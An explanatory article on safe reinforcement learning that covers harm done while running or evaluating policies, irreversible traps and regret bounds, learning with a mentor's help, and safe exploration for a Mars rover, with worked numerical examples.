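# Irreversible Damage and Safety Costs When Reinforcement Learning Policies Are Run

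## What it costs to run a policy: data and harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Its early successes came in games and simulators, where a bad move loses a few points and the program starts again. On a road or in a hospital, the same trial and error can do lasting damage. Research on limiting that damage is called safe reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximize reward in problems where reasonable performance or safety constraints matter "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Harm done during learning still counts, even if the finished system behaves well.

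The harm a system does while it runs is distinct from the amount of data it needs to learn. Trying to reduce one can increase the other, but people easily confuse them because both grow the longer the system runs.

*Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) uses the example of a cooling plant controller that acts every five minutes, where the danger is overheating. At each step the controller reads the *state*, which consists of the temperatures, the load and the weather. It then takes an *action*, such as setting a pump speed, and receives a *reward*, a single number that might represent the electricity saved. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one run from start to end, here a day of 288 decisions, and the *return* is the total reward over the episode. The mathematical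 model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

### Exploring and evaluating

Engineers have two reasons to run a policy they do not fully trust. The first is exploration, in which the controller tries unfamiliar actions because one of them may be better than anything it does now. A common method, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action some small fraction of the time. Another, R-MAX, adds a bonus as large as the highest possible reward to any step the system does not yet know well, so that its planning leads it there. Neither method accounts for danger. García and Fernández point out that epsilon-greedy exploration may constantly crash a model helicopter in a hovering task, because a learner without outside knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

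The second reason is to evaluate a policy that is finished, at least for now, before relying on it. The simplest procedure, on-policy Monte Carlo evaluation, is to run this *target policy* for many episodes and average the returns. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (2023) notes that this often takes extensive interaction with the real system. An untested controller can overheat the plant during an evaluation as easily as during training, even though nobody is trying anything new.

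### Counting episodes

The *statistical cost* of an evaluation is the number of episodes it takes to reach a stated accuracy. Suppose each episode gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's value, meaning one that is right on average, and that these estimates have variance V. The average of n independent episodes then has variance V/n, and its standard error, the typical size of its miss, is the square root of V/n. Setting that equal to a wanted standard error e and solving for n gives

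n = V/e².

Halving the error of an evaluation takes four times as many episodes. So much research on evaluation tries to reduce variance because halving the variance halves the number of episodes needed for the same error.

### Counting harm

The *safety cost* is the harm done by the actions taken while a policy runs. To measure it, we record a second number at every step, alongside the reward. In the plant, this number could be 1 for every five-minute period in which the temperature is above its limit and 0 otherwise. The expected sum of these costs over an episode, written J^c, is the policy's expected harm per episode. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds this cost function and a limit d on J^c to an ordinary Markov decision process. The task is then to find the policy with the highest expected return among those for which J^c is at most d.

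Subtracting a penalty for overheating from the reward would keep a single number, and it would work if everyone agreed on how much an overheated hall should count against the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why this approach tends to fail. First, a designer cannot check in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small makes the system reckless, while one that is too large may keep it from learning anything. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not keep the system safe during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the test environments that came with that work, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is good enough, reckless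 driving can be more profitable than careful driving. Under a constraint, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it.

A limit on J^c is still a weak kind of safety. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort safety constraints into three levels. The strongest hold at every step, the next hold with a stated probability, and the weakest only encourage safe behavior. They put limits on the expected total cost of a run in the weakest group. The same expected cost of 0.1 per day could describe a plant that runs slightly warm for five minutes every tenth day or one that has a fire scored at 1,000 once in ten thousand days.

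With both quantities defined, the total follows. If an evaluation takes n episodes and each does J^c of harm on average, then

total expected harm = episodes needed × harm per episode = (V/e²) × J^c.

Here V and J^c both refer to the policy that actually runs, and the formula assumes that the number of episodes is fixed in advance and that they can all take place. In exploration the policy changes as it learns, so the product becomes a sum of the harm done by each successive policy. Ray and colleagues recommend a similar measure for training. Their "cost rate" is the average safety cost over all of training, including early mistakes, and they report it separately from the final policy's performance and safety.

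*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, defines safety complexity as the amount of training data a learner needs to find a safe policy. Despite its name, this is a statistical measure, since it counts samples, not the damage done in collecting them.

### Fewer episodes, more harm

Nothing obliges engineers to measure a policy by running that same policy. In *off-policy evaluation* they run a *behavior policy* instead and correct for the difference. The correction is the *importance weight*: the target policy's probability of an action divided by the behavior policy's probability of the same action. If the behavior policy takes an action four times as often as the target policy would, each resulting reward counts for a quarter. Write π(a) for the target policy's probability of action a, μ(a) for the behavior policy's, and r(a) for the reward. The average weighted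 reward under the behavior policy is

Σ μ(a) × [π(a)/μ(a)] × r(a) = Σ π(a) × r(a),

which is the target policy's own average. The μ's cancel, and the estimate is unbiased. The cancellation has one condition: the behavior policy must give some probability to every action the target policy might take. An action that never occurs cannot be weighted up.

An episode's weight is the product of the weights for each decision. If the target policy gives the action taken a 10 percent higher probability than the behavior policy does at each of the 288 steps in a day, the day's weight is roughly 800 billion. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (2017) warns that importance sampling often has much higher variance than on-policy evaluation when the behavior policy was set by circumstance rather than by design. A well-designed behavior policy can bring the variance below the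 on-policy level.

A small calculation shows how this can affect harm. In a simplified plant with one decision per day, keeping the chillers running earns a reward of 10, while cutting them early overheats the hall and earns −60. The target policy is a new controller that cuts them early 10 percent of the time, so its true value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3. The engineers know the controller's probabilities but not the rewards, and want to measure its value with a standard error of 1.

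| Chance that the behavior policy cuts the chillers | Variance per episode | Episodes needed | Overheatings per episode | Expected overheatings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,874 | 1,874 | 0.02 | 37.5 |
| 10% (the target policy itself) | 441 | 441 | 0.10 | 44.1 |
| 40% | 216 | 216 | 0.40 | 86.4 |

The 40 percent policy gives the estimate the lowest possible variance. For a single decision with fixed rewards, this happens when the behavior policy takes each action in proportion to the target policy's probability times the size of the reward, here 9 to 6. The large negative reward affects the estimate most, so sampling it more often than the target policy would makes the estimate more precise. The evaluation takes about half as many days as running the target policy, but overheats the hall nearly twice as many times. The weights correct the estimate by counting each bad day for only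 a quarter in the average, but they don't reduce the actual overheating.

Cutting the chillers less often prevents few of the overheatings. Cutting only 2 percent of the time lowers the expected total from 44 to 37 or 38 and takes more than four times as many days. With this estimator and this accuracy, the total stays above 36 however rarely the behavior policy cuts. If it never cuts at all, the harm disappears, but the condition for an unbiased estimate no longer holds, and the engineers would get 9 where the true value is 3.

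In real plants, a low-variance behavior policy is not always the more dangerous one. It depends on whether the informative actions are also the harmful ones. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, lower variance did come with a higher cost per episode. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a parallel "safety paradox" in training. As a policy becomes safer, the learner sees fewer constraint violations, so its estimate of where safe operation is possible gets worse, which eventually undermines the policy's safety.

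### Regret

Learning theory measures what a learner loses while learning as *regret*, the reward a reference policy would have collected minus the reward the learner collected over the same period. The reference is usually the best possible policy. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) instead use a mentor who may be imperfect, and they start the mentor and the learner from the same state. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per step goes to zero over time.

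Unlike a sample count, regret reflects harm to the extent that harm lowers the reward, but it mixes harm with ordinary underperformance. In the small plant, a day of overheating earns 70 less than a day with the chillers running. A regret of 700 could therefore come from ten days of overheating, or from an overcautious controller that wasted 700 units of electricity over a summer and harmed nobody. Averaging over time hides more, because any fixed loss, however large, shrinks toward zero per step as the horizon grows. An algorithm can therefore meet a no-regret guarantee despite very large losses in its first week.

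The guarantee also assumes that the learner can recover from any error. Plaut and colleagues observe that nearly all of learning theory makes this assumption, explicitly or implicitly. The assumption allows an algorithm to try everything.

### Mistakes with no way back

An action is *irreversible* if it makes some earlier state unreachable under every policy. A *trap* is a low-reward state, or set of states, that no policy can leave. An environment is *ergodic* if every state can eventually be reached from every other state under some policy. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe an ergodic environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They add that most physical systems are not ergodic, because they would break before any reasonable amount of exploration was done.

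Textbooks also use "ergodic" in a stricter sense. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a classical definition under which each fixed, deterministic policy must end up circulating in the same group of states wherever it starts. A valve that a controller can open, close or leave alone is ergodic in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense, because there is always a way back. It fails the stricter test because a policy of leaving the valve alone keeps it open or closed forever, depending on how it began. The looser sense is the useful one for safe exploration, where the question is whether a way back exists at all.

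Even the looser sense of reversibility is an imperfect guide to harm. It sets no limit on recovery time, so fire damage to a plant counts as reversible even if rebuilding takes two years. It also doesn't account for injuries. Ray and colleagues object that a rule against irreversible actions forbids good ones as well as bad. Scrapping a worn-out chiller is irreversible but may be the right thing to do. Irreversibility matters most when it coincides with harm, as it does in a trap.

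Much of the field assumes that environments have no traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) criticizes this focus on ergodic models but concedes that a learner's prospects are bleak without the assumption.

### The argument for counting harm separately

Earlier researchers designed behavior policies to reduce variance in policy evaluation without asking whether those policies were safe to run. In the published version of *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chen, Liu and Zhang warn that such policies "may lead to severe damage during online executions". They argue that some of this damage is irreversible, and that an unsafe action does harm when the system executes it, however good the resulting estimate is. They therefore look for the behavior policy with the lowest variance that satisfies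 a safety constraint.

Researchers raised this concern about exploration before they applied it to evaluation. In 2015, García and Fernández wrote that random exploration can lead into traps and that learners should avoid such states from the earliest steps. Taxonomies of AI safety problems from 2016 and 2017 included safe exploration, and Ray and colleagues later called the problem a natural consequence of learning by trial and error. Chen and colleagues add that measuring a policy also involves running it in the world.

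Treating harm as another expense, like electricity or staff time, is reasonable for a slightly warm hall, but the comparison fails in three ways when the harm is serious.

The party that wants the estimate normally pays for the samples, but others may bear the harm. García and Fernández note that damage may fall on the agent, the learning system or "external entities". In the table above, an operator who switches from the target policy to the 40 percent policy saves 225 days of testing, while the people who use the hall experience about 42 more overheatings. A comparison based only on the number of episodes would leave out those overheatings.

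**More data does not undo harm.** An unlucky first week distorts an estimate less as later weeks of data are added, but the harm from each week adds to the total. Plaut and colleagues write that a self-driving car "cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly later". In *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) define an unsafe trial as one that causes an irrecoverable loss, such as a broken machine or a threat to life.

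Running a policy may cause damage that ends the learning. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot with two routes. The direct route earns 90 points for a successful trip but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1 percent chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route earns 80. The direct route has the higher average for a single trip, about 89 points, but a destroyed robot earns nothing from then on, so by the twenty-third trip the safe route has the higher expected total. The same problem affects the formula for total harm, which assumes that all the episodes can happen. If each day of testing carried a 1 percent chance of permanently wrecking the cooling plant, an evaluation that needed 441 days would have about a 1.2 percent chance of reaching its last day with the plant intact.

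## The two-door problem: learning when one mistake is permanent

A example with two actions, which Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, shows why more data cannot protect a learner from a permanent mistake. The actions are like two doors. One leads to a state with high reward and the other to a state with low reward, and the learner can never leave either state. Nothing it can observe beforehand tells the doors apart.

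Set the high reward at 1 per step and the low reward at 0, and let T, the horizon, be the number of steps after the choice. Heaven may be on the left or on the right. The learner opens the left door with some probability p, which is the same in both worlds because it has seen nothing that differs between them. If Heaven is on the left, the learner lands in Hell with probability 1 − p, and its expected regret is (1 − p)T. If Heaven is on the right, its expected regret is pT. The two add up to T, so

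larger of the two expected regrets ≥ T/2.

A learner that picks a door by tossing a fair coin has an expected regret of T/2 in both worlds. One that opens the left door with probability 0.9 has an expected regret of 0.1T in the first world and 0.9T in the second.

More experience doesn't help the learner here as more episodes help engineers measure a policy's value, because the learner can tell the two worlds apart only after the door has shut. A learner in Hell soon knows that it chose wrongly, but it cannot go back. Extending the horizon from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000 raises the lower bound on worst-case regret from 500 to 500,000, which is still one half per step. Regret that grows in proportion to the horizon is called linear, and a no-regret guarantee requires slower growth.

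The two-door problem arises even when the good door only keeps the learner where it already is. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an environment where a learner receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions. Every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two environments.

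### What the usual guarantees assume

Many algorithms have proofs of sublinear regret, so those proofs must rely on assumptions that exclude this problem. Some assume resets, which return the learner to the doors after each episode, so a wrong choice spoils only one episode and teaches the learner which door to open next time. Others assume that the environment has no traps.

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) assumes that the environment has no traps. Its algorithm, UCRL2, considers all the environments that fit the data so far, within statistical error. It picks the one where the learner could earn the most reward and follows a near-optimal policy for it. If the estimate of reward was too high, the new data eventually rule that environment out. Because an untried action could always be excellent, this method steers the learner toward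 actions it has not tried.

The proof relies on a quantity called the *diameter*, D. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. D is the largest of these averages. In an environment with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

regret after T steps ≤ 34 × D × S × √(A × T × log(T/δ)),

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The right-hand side grows roughly with the square root of T, so the average regret per step goes to zero as long as D is finite. No policy leads out of a trap, however, so a trap makes D infinite and the bound empty.

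The bound weakens as the way back gets longer. Suppose both rooms behind the doors had slow exits, so that the longest journey between any two of the three states took 10 steps on average. With δ at 5 percent, the bound would drop below T, the most the learner could lose, after about 43 million steps. If the longest journey took 1,000 steps, the bound would not drop below T until about 630 billion steps. UCRL2 would usually do much better than its bound, but some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, for sufficiently large environments and horizons, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015 × √(D × S × A × T) in some environment. They write that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting bounds, because exploration may take the learner into a bad part of the environment, and leaving it may take up to D steps.

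An infinite diameter can be harmless, since it also occurs when a model includes states that can't be reached. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that UCRL and similar optimistic algorithms can have linear regret in such environments, and presents TUCRL, an algorithm that avoids it. A learner using TUCRL still can't leave Hell once it enters.

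Jaksch and colleagues at least compare the learner with an optimal policy on that policy's own path. Other definitions of regret compare the two only in the states the learner reaches. Once the learner is in Hell, every action earns 0, so the best policy from there also earns 0 and the learner adds no further regret. Under Jaksch and colleagues' definition, its regret after 1,000 steps is 1,000. Kosoy notes that one common definition for episodic learning leaves out the loss from traps in this way. Algorithms that meet that definition for sufficiently general classes of environments "eventually enter *every trap they encounter*", because they keep exploring at random.

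### Exploring until something breaks

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker goal. It requires only that the learner eventually do as well as any agent could from the situation it has ended up in, whatever mistakes it made earlier. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this goal is dangerous.

The theorem concerns agents that act forever without resets and must be prepared for any computable environment, meaning any whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value achievable from its current position. The theorem also requires "No Heaven", the assumption that in the agent's actual environment, no course of action keeps it close to the maximum reward forever.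 If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and this assumption holds, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

The event of interest is the agent's destruction. It stays accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would destroy the agent with at least some minimum probability ε. If such opportunities permanently stop occurring, the authors call the agent "incapacitated". The word fits a capable system in the real world, where losing every means of self-destruction would mean losing most other means of acting too. The authors acknowledge that it poorly describes a chess program, which could never destroy itself anyway.

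The proof relies on the requirement that the agent eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Suppose the agent tries some plan a thousand times and then gives it up. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximum reward forever after the thousand-and-first attempt. An agent that never makes that attempt would not be optimal there, so it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every later attempt. It therefore tries every plan infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. If one of those plans is fatal with probability ε each time, the chance of surviving k separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k. If ε is 0.001, fewer than one agent in 20,000 would survive 10,000 attempts.

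The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward has no reason to try anything else. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a learner that has opened the right door. It applies where danger keeps coming back and reward stays below the maximum, as in most places where people would use a robot. For a weaker form of optimality, which requires convergence only on average over time, the authors prove a slightly weaker result, that the event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible.

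An obvious objection is that no sensible agent explores like this. A Bayesian agent, which starts with probabilities over possible environments and updates them as it learns, can decide that another experiment isn't worth the reward it would give up. Cohen and colleagues agree, and give an example in which action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially puts the probability that the date never comes at 1/2. With future rewards discounted by 10 percent per step, trying action 1 at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it raises the probability that the date never comes to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent takes the certain 0.5 from then on.

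If the payoff begins at step 101, this agent never finds out. It has given up asymptotic optimality, which the authors consider reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and never testing the idea. He was cautious because of what he already believed about falling. An agent that initially underestimates a danger will walk into it while maximizing expected reward, and one that gives the two doors even odds still loses half the horizon on average. The Bayesian reply shows that an agent need not explore forever, but it leaves open where the agent would get the beliefs that make stopping safe.

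### One run is not the average run

Like most reinforcement learning agents, the Bayesian agent judges its options by expected reward, which is an average over many runs. Baumann and colleagues point out that this average, which they call the ensemble average, can differ from the time average, which is taken along a single long run. When the two agree, the reward process is ergodic. Here the word describes rewards rather than whether the agent can get back from one state to another.

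In the two-door problem, half of the learners that toss a coin earn 1 per step forever and the other half earn nothing. Their ensemble average is 0.5 per step, but no individual learner receives that amount.

The main example in the tutorial by Baumann and colleagues is a betting game that contains no trap. A player starts with 100 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50 percent, and tails takes away 40 percent. The expected gain of 5 percent a round favors staking everything, but a typical player loses about 5 percent a round, because one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is around 13,000 because a few players make enormous fortunes, but the typical player has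 about 0.50 left and only about 14 percent of players are ahead.

Standard training does not correct for this. When researchers trained agents on the game with proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the agents learned to bet less recklessly but still lost money over time. Betting a quarter of one's wealth each round would maximize growth along a single run, at about 0.6 percent a round. Some remedies in the tutorial train the agent to maximize this kind of growth rate instead of the expected total.

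The ensemble average is a fair guide for someone who makes many small, independent bets and can pool the results. But a patient has only one course of treatment, and a city has only one power grid. A policy that does well on average across many hypothetical patients or grids may still do irreversible damage to the real one.

### The value of waiting

Economists found a reason for caution that holds even if expected value is all that matters. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about the development of natural areas, and Claude Henry, writing about investment, separately argued that an irreversible decision gives up an easily overlooked benefit, the chance to use information that arrives later.

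Suppose an irreversible project gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 with probability 0.4. Going ahead now is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

That is better than nothing, so a planner who compares building only with never building will build. If the planner can first learn how the project would turn out, and then build only on good news, the plan is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The planner should give up no more than the difference of 4 in exchange for the delay. If each year of waiting cut the value of the plan by 10 percent, the plan would still be worth more after a ten-year wait than immediate action.

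Waiting helps because it avoids a permanent loss. If the planner could build immediately and reverse a failure for a total loss of 1, building immediately would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, and waiting would add only 0.4. The forecast also has to be accurate enough to change the decision. Suppose it is right with probability q, whether or not the project is sound. Acting only on a favorable forecast is then worth 10 × (q − 0.4). A forecast that is right 80 percent of the time gives the plan a value of 4. At 60 percent the value drops to 2, which is no better than building immediately.

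All of this depends on being able to get information before acting. A government, for example, can commission a survey of a valley before flooding it. In the two-door problem, the learner on its own can find out what is behind a door only by opening it, so waiting has value only if someone else provides that information.

### Asking someone who knows

Kosoy gives the agent an advisor. At each step the agent either acts itself or delegates to the advisor and watches what it does. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it must have at least some small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run. It can otherwise be mediocre. In the two-door problem, delegating once is enough, because such an advisor always opens the right door.

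In larger environments, the agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and drops any that become too improbable. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and works out the best action under it. Before acting, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

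Kosoy discounts future rewards, so the agent in effect plans over H steps. Regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations. The constants increase with the number of hypotheses. The method needs finite lists of hypotheses, states and actions, but it allows the agent to end up better than its advisor.

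Maillard and colleagues (2019) use a different kind of help in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*. Their learner specifies a policy and receives rollouts, which are records of what happens when that policy runs. In a large class of environments with traps, regret grows with the square root of T while the learner requests only about log T steps of rollout. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that the bounds contain a factor for how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst case both the regret and the amount of help become linear. Also, unless a faithful simulator produces the rollouts, somebody has to run the policy in the real world, which risks the same irreversible damage.

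Cohen and colleagues also built an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20 percent chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Mentee deferred on about 7 percent of steps and outscored both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Its exploration is safe, but Cohen and colleagues don't guarantee that the rest of its behavior is. Mentee could still misjudge an unfamiliar situation and destroy itself while trying to collect reward.

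### A guarantee for worlds that never repeat

With a finite number of states, an agent can eventually ask about each one. But a surgeon or a driver never meets exactly the same situation twice, so an agent doing such work has to judge when an old answer still applies. Plaut, Zhu and Russell first studied this for an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. The payoff at each step is the probability of getting through that step safely, and the overall score is the product of these probabilities. The total risk therefore has to go to zero as the horizon grows, and a low average risk is not enough.

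They first show that, in general, even with a mentor who can always avoid catastrophe, an algorithm either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. They get around this by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, which contains the Heaven or Hell problem, extends this to agents that must also earn reward. The proof uses three successive reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

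The first starts with an ordinary learner that predicts the mentor's action and always receives the correct answer afterward. Plaut and colleagues convert it into one that receives the answer only when it queries the mentor. It queries at random on a small fraction of steps and learns only from those. Errors are still harmless at this stage.

The second reduction adds the possibility of catastrophe. The learner from the first stage proposes an action, and the agent looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If the match is close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. The threshold for "close enough" gets stricter as the horizon gets longer, because small risks have more time to add up.

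The third reduction adds reward without changing the algorithm. The agent can do worse than the mentor by reaching worse states or by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. The algorithm never observes payoffs, so its guarantee holds for all suitable payoff functions, including ones built from the environment's transition probabilities. The agent's states therefore stay statistically close to those the mentor would have reached. The agent's regret is at most T + 1 times its total shortfall in avoiding catastrophe. Because that shortfall shrinks to zero as T grows, the regret grows more slowly than T.

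The resulting theorem covers environments with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Both the agent's regret and its number of questions grow sublinearly with the number of steps, T. Regret is measured against the mentor's own run, so an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven incurs regret at every step. If that happens with probability q, the regret is about qT, which is sublinear only if q goes to zero as T grows. The guarantee therefore rules out a fixed chance of early, permanent ruin.

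**The result depends on an assumption called local generalization.** If the mentor's action was right in one situation, taking it in a similar situation must be almost as good as asking again, with a loss of at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray measuring 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail when spots are described only by size, and the agent would need a description that treats the two spots as different. Without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

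The assumption also makes learning slow when each situation takes many numbers to describe, because the agent has to ask questions throughout the whole space of situations. If n is the number of dimensions, the bounds on regret and questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions | Growth of the bound | Questions per step over a million steps | Steps needed to reach 1 question per 100 |
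|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 53% | 10^44 |

A camera image has far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest starting with existing data so that the agent doesn't have to ask about everything. They also assume that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. In practice, it would have to detect every unfamiliar situation, which remains a major open problem.

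The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is. An agent that follows its mentor through the wrong door has zero regret relative to the mentor, since both end up in Hell. A mentor acting in the real world can do harm while demonstrating, so asking for help reduces the safety cost only if the mentor is safer than the agent.

Some supervisors instead block dangerous actions during training. Cohen and colleagues prefer this to their own method when a person can recognize the danger in time, but they doubt that people always can. In a complex environment, a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is unfamiliar, without knowing that it is dangerous.

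Without a mentor, a learner needs another source of knowledge, such as a map that shows which steps it can retrace. Plaut and colleagues suggest that the learner might also learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people become more careful about food after surviving serious food poisoning. Their model doesn't yet allow for this.

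## The Mars rover: exploring only where there is a way back

A rover on Mars can see the ground around it, so unlike the learner at the two doors, it can find out something about a place before entering it. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel modeled NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, a rover that stays upright on slopes of up to 45 degrees but can climb slopes of only about 5 degrees without slipping. It can therefore drive into many craters that it cannot leave. Because of a 16.6-minute radio delay, it can travel about 20 meters before new instructions arrive, so it has to judge for itself whether it can get back.

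Moldovan and Abbeel object that researchers present ergodicity as "a harmless technical assumption" when it rarely holds in practice. People are more careful than algorithms that rely on this assumption. A novice flying a model helicopter keeps it low enough to land safely if the power is cut, and a skier avoids a valley with no lift out.

### Safety as the chance of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel choose a home state and suppose that someone recalls the rover at a random time. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if some return policy, followed from wherever the rover then is, satisfies

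probability of reaching home ≥ δ.

The probability accounts for the time of the recall, chance events along the way and the rover's uncertainty about the terrain. The rover represents that uncertainty as a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible model of its surroundings. In the Mars experiment, the chance of a recall is 1 in 1,000 at every step. The designer usually sets δ below 1 because an unlucky sequence of events could break almost any machine. In an ergodic environment, every policy is δ-safe, so the constraint has no effect.

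An earlier workshop paper by Moldovan and Abbeel compares this definition with two others. A chemical plant might need its expected revenue to stay above a minimum while it tries new settings. A helicopter might need to stay within speed and tilt limits set by an expert pilot. Requiring a way back suits a robot crawling through earthquake rubble, where nobody can list the dangerous places in advance. The 2012 method also allows a deadline for the return, which would exclude a way home that takes two years.

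### Simpler definitions that fail

The safety condition applies to whole policies because whether a state is safe can depend on the policy, although a list of safe states would be easier to work with. Suppose a patch of soft sand traps the rover in one crossing out of ten. At a safety level of 0.8, a plan with two crossings is acceptable, because the rover gets through both with probability 0.81. A third crossing lowers that to 0.73, and a rover that keeps crossing forever is certain to get trapped eventually. Moldovan and Abbeel give an abstract example in which a safe policy and a fatal one use the same state and action. *RECREG* (2026), which describes a method for switching a learner to a recovery policy, similarly points out that a state nobody has marked as unsafe can still be dangerous if the current policy is likely to lead from it to a state that is marked unsafe.

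Moldovan and Abbeel require one return policy that works well enough across all the models the rover considers possible. It would not be enough to require only that a way back exist in each model. Imagine a plateau with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, where the rover gives each arrangement a probability of 0.5. A return policy exists in both cases, so the plateau would pass this looser test with certainty, but a rover that goes there has to guess which exit to take.

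A planner could also check safety in an average of the models, but this can make risky actions look safe. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the rover can climb a certain slope, and that it will either succeed on its first attempt or fail every time. Its chance of getting back up is then 50 percent, however often it tries. In the average model, the rover's ability isn't fixed and each attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of success, so the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99.9 percent and the slope looks safe.

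The correct definition is hard to compute. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a map on which the way home passes through a series of gates. Each gate opens if at least one of three statements is true, and the rover considers every combination of true and false statements possible. The rover has a chance of getting home only if some combination opens every gate, and finding out whether one does means solving the puzzle.

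### A stricter constraint that a computer can solve

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the difficulty by solving an easier problem with a stricter safety requirement. They go back to the average model but subtract a penalty for each step whose outcome is uncertain. Let P be the unknown true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and let p be its average under the belief. The correction for taking that action is

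σ = Σ E[min(0, P − p)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states. It is zero if the rover already knows the probabilities, and otherwise negative. They prove that the corrected model never overstates the chance of return.

On the doubtful slope, the correction subtracts 0.5 for every attempt, which lowers the estimated chance of getting back up from 1 to 0. This estimate is safe but pessimistic because it is below the true value of 0.5. Half the correction would give exactly 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel likewise found that the correction was twice as large as it needed to be in their grid worlds.

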